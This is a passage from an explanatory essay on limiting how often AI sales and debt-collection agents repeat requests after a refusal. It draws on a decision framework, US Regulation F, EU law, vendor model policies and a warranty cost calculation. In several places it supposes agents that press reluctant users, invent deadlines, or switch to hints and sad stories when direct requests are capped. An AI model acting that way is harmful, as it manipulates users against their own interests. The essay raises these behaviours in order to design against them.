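Handing the conversation to a person may not protect the user. In the Chinese debt study, human callers often pressed harder than the machine, so passing a reluctant borrower to a collector could increase the pressure. A handover is more likely to help if the user asks for it, or if the employee can do something the agent can't, such as approve a lower payment.

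The agent can also drop the subject, which is the right response to a clear refusal, but it should not end the whole conversation if the user still needs something. When the user is trying to leave, the companion-app ratings give some support for letting them go. For a refused sale or donation, the case for stopping again rests on the argument that the person has answered the question.

### When silence is the better choice

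Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, offer a more formal way to make this decision. Their framework gives an agent four options at every point: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a suggestion, while acting changes something outside the conversation. The agent compares its best permitted action with silence:

Δ = max *Q*(*a*) − *Q*(silent)

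where *a* is any permitted action other than silence and *Q* is the expected benefit now and later, minus costs such as interruption, mistakes and loss of privacy. The agent speaks only if Δ is above zero. The value of silence includes the chance to speak later, so an agent that says nothing more to Dana today doesn't give up every future donation.

The framework keeps permission separate from this calculation. A record lists what the user has authorized, and only a verified consent, withdrawal or change of scope can alter it. The agent must not infer permission from the user's behavior, and it can't take an action that requires permission it doesn't have, however large the expected benefit.

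A designer could treat refusals the same way. When Dana says she doesn't want to donate, the system would remove donation requests from its permitted actions, and it could not restore them because it predicted she might still give. This is safer than a penalty in the reward, which a large enough expected gain can outweigh. But a system that needs proof of a refusal will keep asking while it is unsure, so it seems better to accept weak evidence of refusal and require strong evidence of consent.

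The framework also applies to the question "May I ask what's putting you off?" Tang and colleagues show that a question has no informational value if no answer could change what the agent believes, may do or should do next. If the agent is going to drop the subject anyway, Dana's reasons won't help it serve her in this chat. If her reasons would change what it does next, it would probably make another appeal.

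This approach protects users only if *Q* includes their interests. A shop that counted only its own profit could use the same formula to justify pressing. Tang and colleagues' definition of proactive service requires the agent's objective to include a benefit that the user endorses or shares. They also warn that a high acceptance rate may come from choosing easy users or persuasive defaults. Their framework organizes the problem but has little long-term evidence behind it. None of the 13 datasets and studies they compare followed individual users over the long term.

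### Rules that limit contact

US debt collection law sets a numerical limit on persistence in Regulation F, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule. The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020). Under CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector is presumed to break the law by calling someone about a debt more than seven times in seven days, or by calling again within seven days of a phone conversation about that debt.

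The limit of seven mainly matters for calls that nobody answers. Once the collector and the consumer have talked, the collector is allowed no more calls for a week, even if the consumer said they didn't want to discuss the debt. The rule limits calls, not requests during a call, so it has to be adapted for a chat, where seven requests would be far too many.

| Rule for debt collectors | Possible equivalent in one conversation |
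|---|---|
| Up to seven unanswered calls in seven days | Mention an ignored offer once more at most |
| No new call for seven days after a conversation | No new request in this chat after a clear no |
| "Stop calling" rules out further phone calls | "Stop asking" ends all requests |
| One message may confirm an opt-out from electronic messages, with nothing added | "Understood, I won't bring it up again", with no last appeal |
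| "Call back on Monday" allows calls only until the next conversation | "Ask me at the end" allows one more request |
| A false "one-time only" discount doesn't excuse an extra call | An invented deadline never reopens the subject |

A debt collector who stays under the call limit can still be found in violation. Six calls in one day can count against the collector, as can calls to someone who has already refused to pay or asked for no more contact. Consumers also don't need to use specific words to say that a time or place is inconvenient, according to the rule's text as reproduced by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2022). The collector is therefore responsible for recognizing the objection, and a chat agent should be too.

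The rule also has weaknesses that a designer can avoid. It counts each debt separately, so a person with three debts could get 21 unanswered calls in a week. A shop that counted requests separately for each product would make the same mistake. Collectors can switch to other channels. NCLC (2022) studied the rule's early effects and found apparent compliance with the call limits, but many consumer advocates saw more emails and texts. Changes during the pandemic make it hard to know how much the rule contributed. An agent with a limit on direct requests might turn to hints and sad stories, so the limit should cover every message that promotes the goal. The CFPB likewise considers the cumulative effect of calls, emails and texts.

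The EU's ban on persistent and unwanted solicitation doesn't specify how many requests count as persistent. In a chat, any request after a clear refusal is unwanted, but a single one might not be persistent. Without a numerical limit, a firm can't evade the ban by stopping just short of it, but it also can't easily program a system to comply. A rule of no requests after a clear refusal would be easy to program and would avoid arguments about how many are too many. Debt collectors need a different version of this rule, since the EU ban makes some allowance for enforcing contracts.

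### What the model's developer allows

Many businesses build their agents on a language model from another company, which may have its own rules about pressuring users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have. It allows a business to restrict what Claude does for users, but not to turn Claude against their basic interests. It also says that, whatever the business instructs, Claude should by default never manipulate users against their own interests through tactics such as false urgency, emotional exploitation, threats or dishonest persuasion.

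Claude should ignore instructions to demean users in ways they wouldn't want, and should not help a business break consumer protection law. It should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but doesn't have to represent their interests. It can bargain hard, for example, but shouldn't invent rival buyers.

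OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also rules out using the company's models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, but it gives businesses more freedom over honesty. Its rule against lying is a default that a business can override with an explicit instruction. In one example, a business tells its bot not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is evasive. OpenAI adds that misleading people may still violate its usage policies. These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the main changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and the model's abilities.

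The Model Spec forbids the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other language model providers as a goal of its own. When a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. A shop's instruction to sell warranties, by contrast, gives the model a legitimate goal.

The two companies' rules could therefore lead to different results if a shop told its agent to invent a deadline. Anthropic doesn't let businesses order their agents to create false urgency. Under OpenAI's rules, whether the agent may comply seems to depend on whether the deadline counts as manipulation or as a falsehood that the business may request. OpenAI justifies giving businesses broad latitude by arguing that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. This argument is less reassuring for a borrower, who can't choose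 a different debt collector.

Neither Anthropic's list of protections nor these OpenAI rules limit how many times an agent may repeat a request, so a polite agent could ask five times without clearly breaking them. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so a business still needs its own limit and tests.

### What a third request costs

A calculation shows how a shop can set that limit too high. Suppose the shop earns $40 on each warranty, spends $20 in staff time on each complaint, and expects $300 in future profit from a typical customer. The table gives assumed results for customers who have refused every earlier request.

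| Request | Chance of a sale | Gain from sales | Chance of a complaint | Chance of losing the customer | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5% | $2.00 | 1% | 0.3% | $1.10 | +$0.90 |
| Third | 2% | $0.80 | 3% | 1% | $3.60 | −$2.80 |
| Fourth | 1% | $0.40 | 5% | 2% | $7.00 | −$6.60 |

For the third request, the expected cost is 3% of $20 plus 1% of $300, or $3.60. A shop that includes this cost would stop after the second request. If the shop counts only sales, it sees a gain in every row, and at one cent per message it will keep asking until the chance of a sale falls below 1 in 4,000.

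Suppose 1,000 customers refuse the first request to buy a warranty. The second request sells 50 warranties, and the third sells one to 19 of the remaining 950 customers. The sales report shows an extra $2,760, but after complaints and lost customers, the shop is $1,760 worse off than if it had stopped at the first refusal.

The shop could discover this with an experiment, but the gain in sales is much easier to detect than the loss of customers. Roughly 150 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in sales from zero to 5%. If 10% of customers leave each year anyway and a second request raises this to 10.6%, the increase would cancel the whole profit from the second request, but detecting it would take about 40,000 customers in each group and a year of waiting. A two-week trial will almost certainly show only the sales.

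Even the full calculation doesn't justify the second request. It counts a customer's annoyance only if the customer complains or leaves, so it leaves out people who refuse politely, put up with being asked again and stay. It also depends on customers being able to leave. Borrowers can't take an existing debt to another collector, so a debt collector would lose almost no customers by asking again. The collector could then profit from many more requests, however unwelcome, which is a good reason for the law to set the limit.
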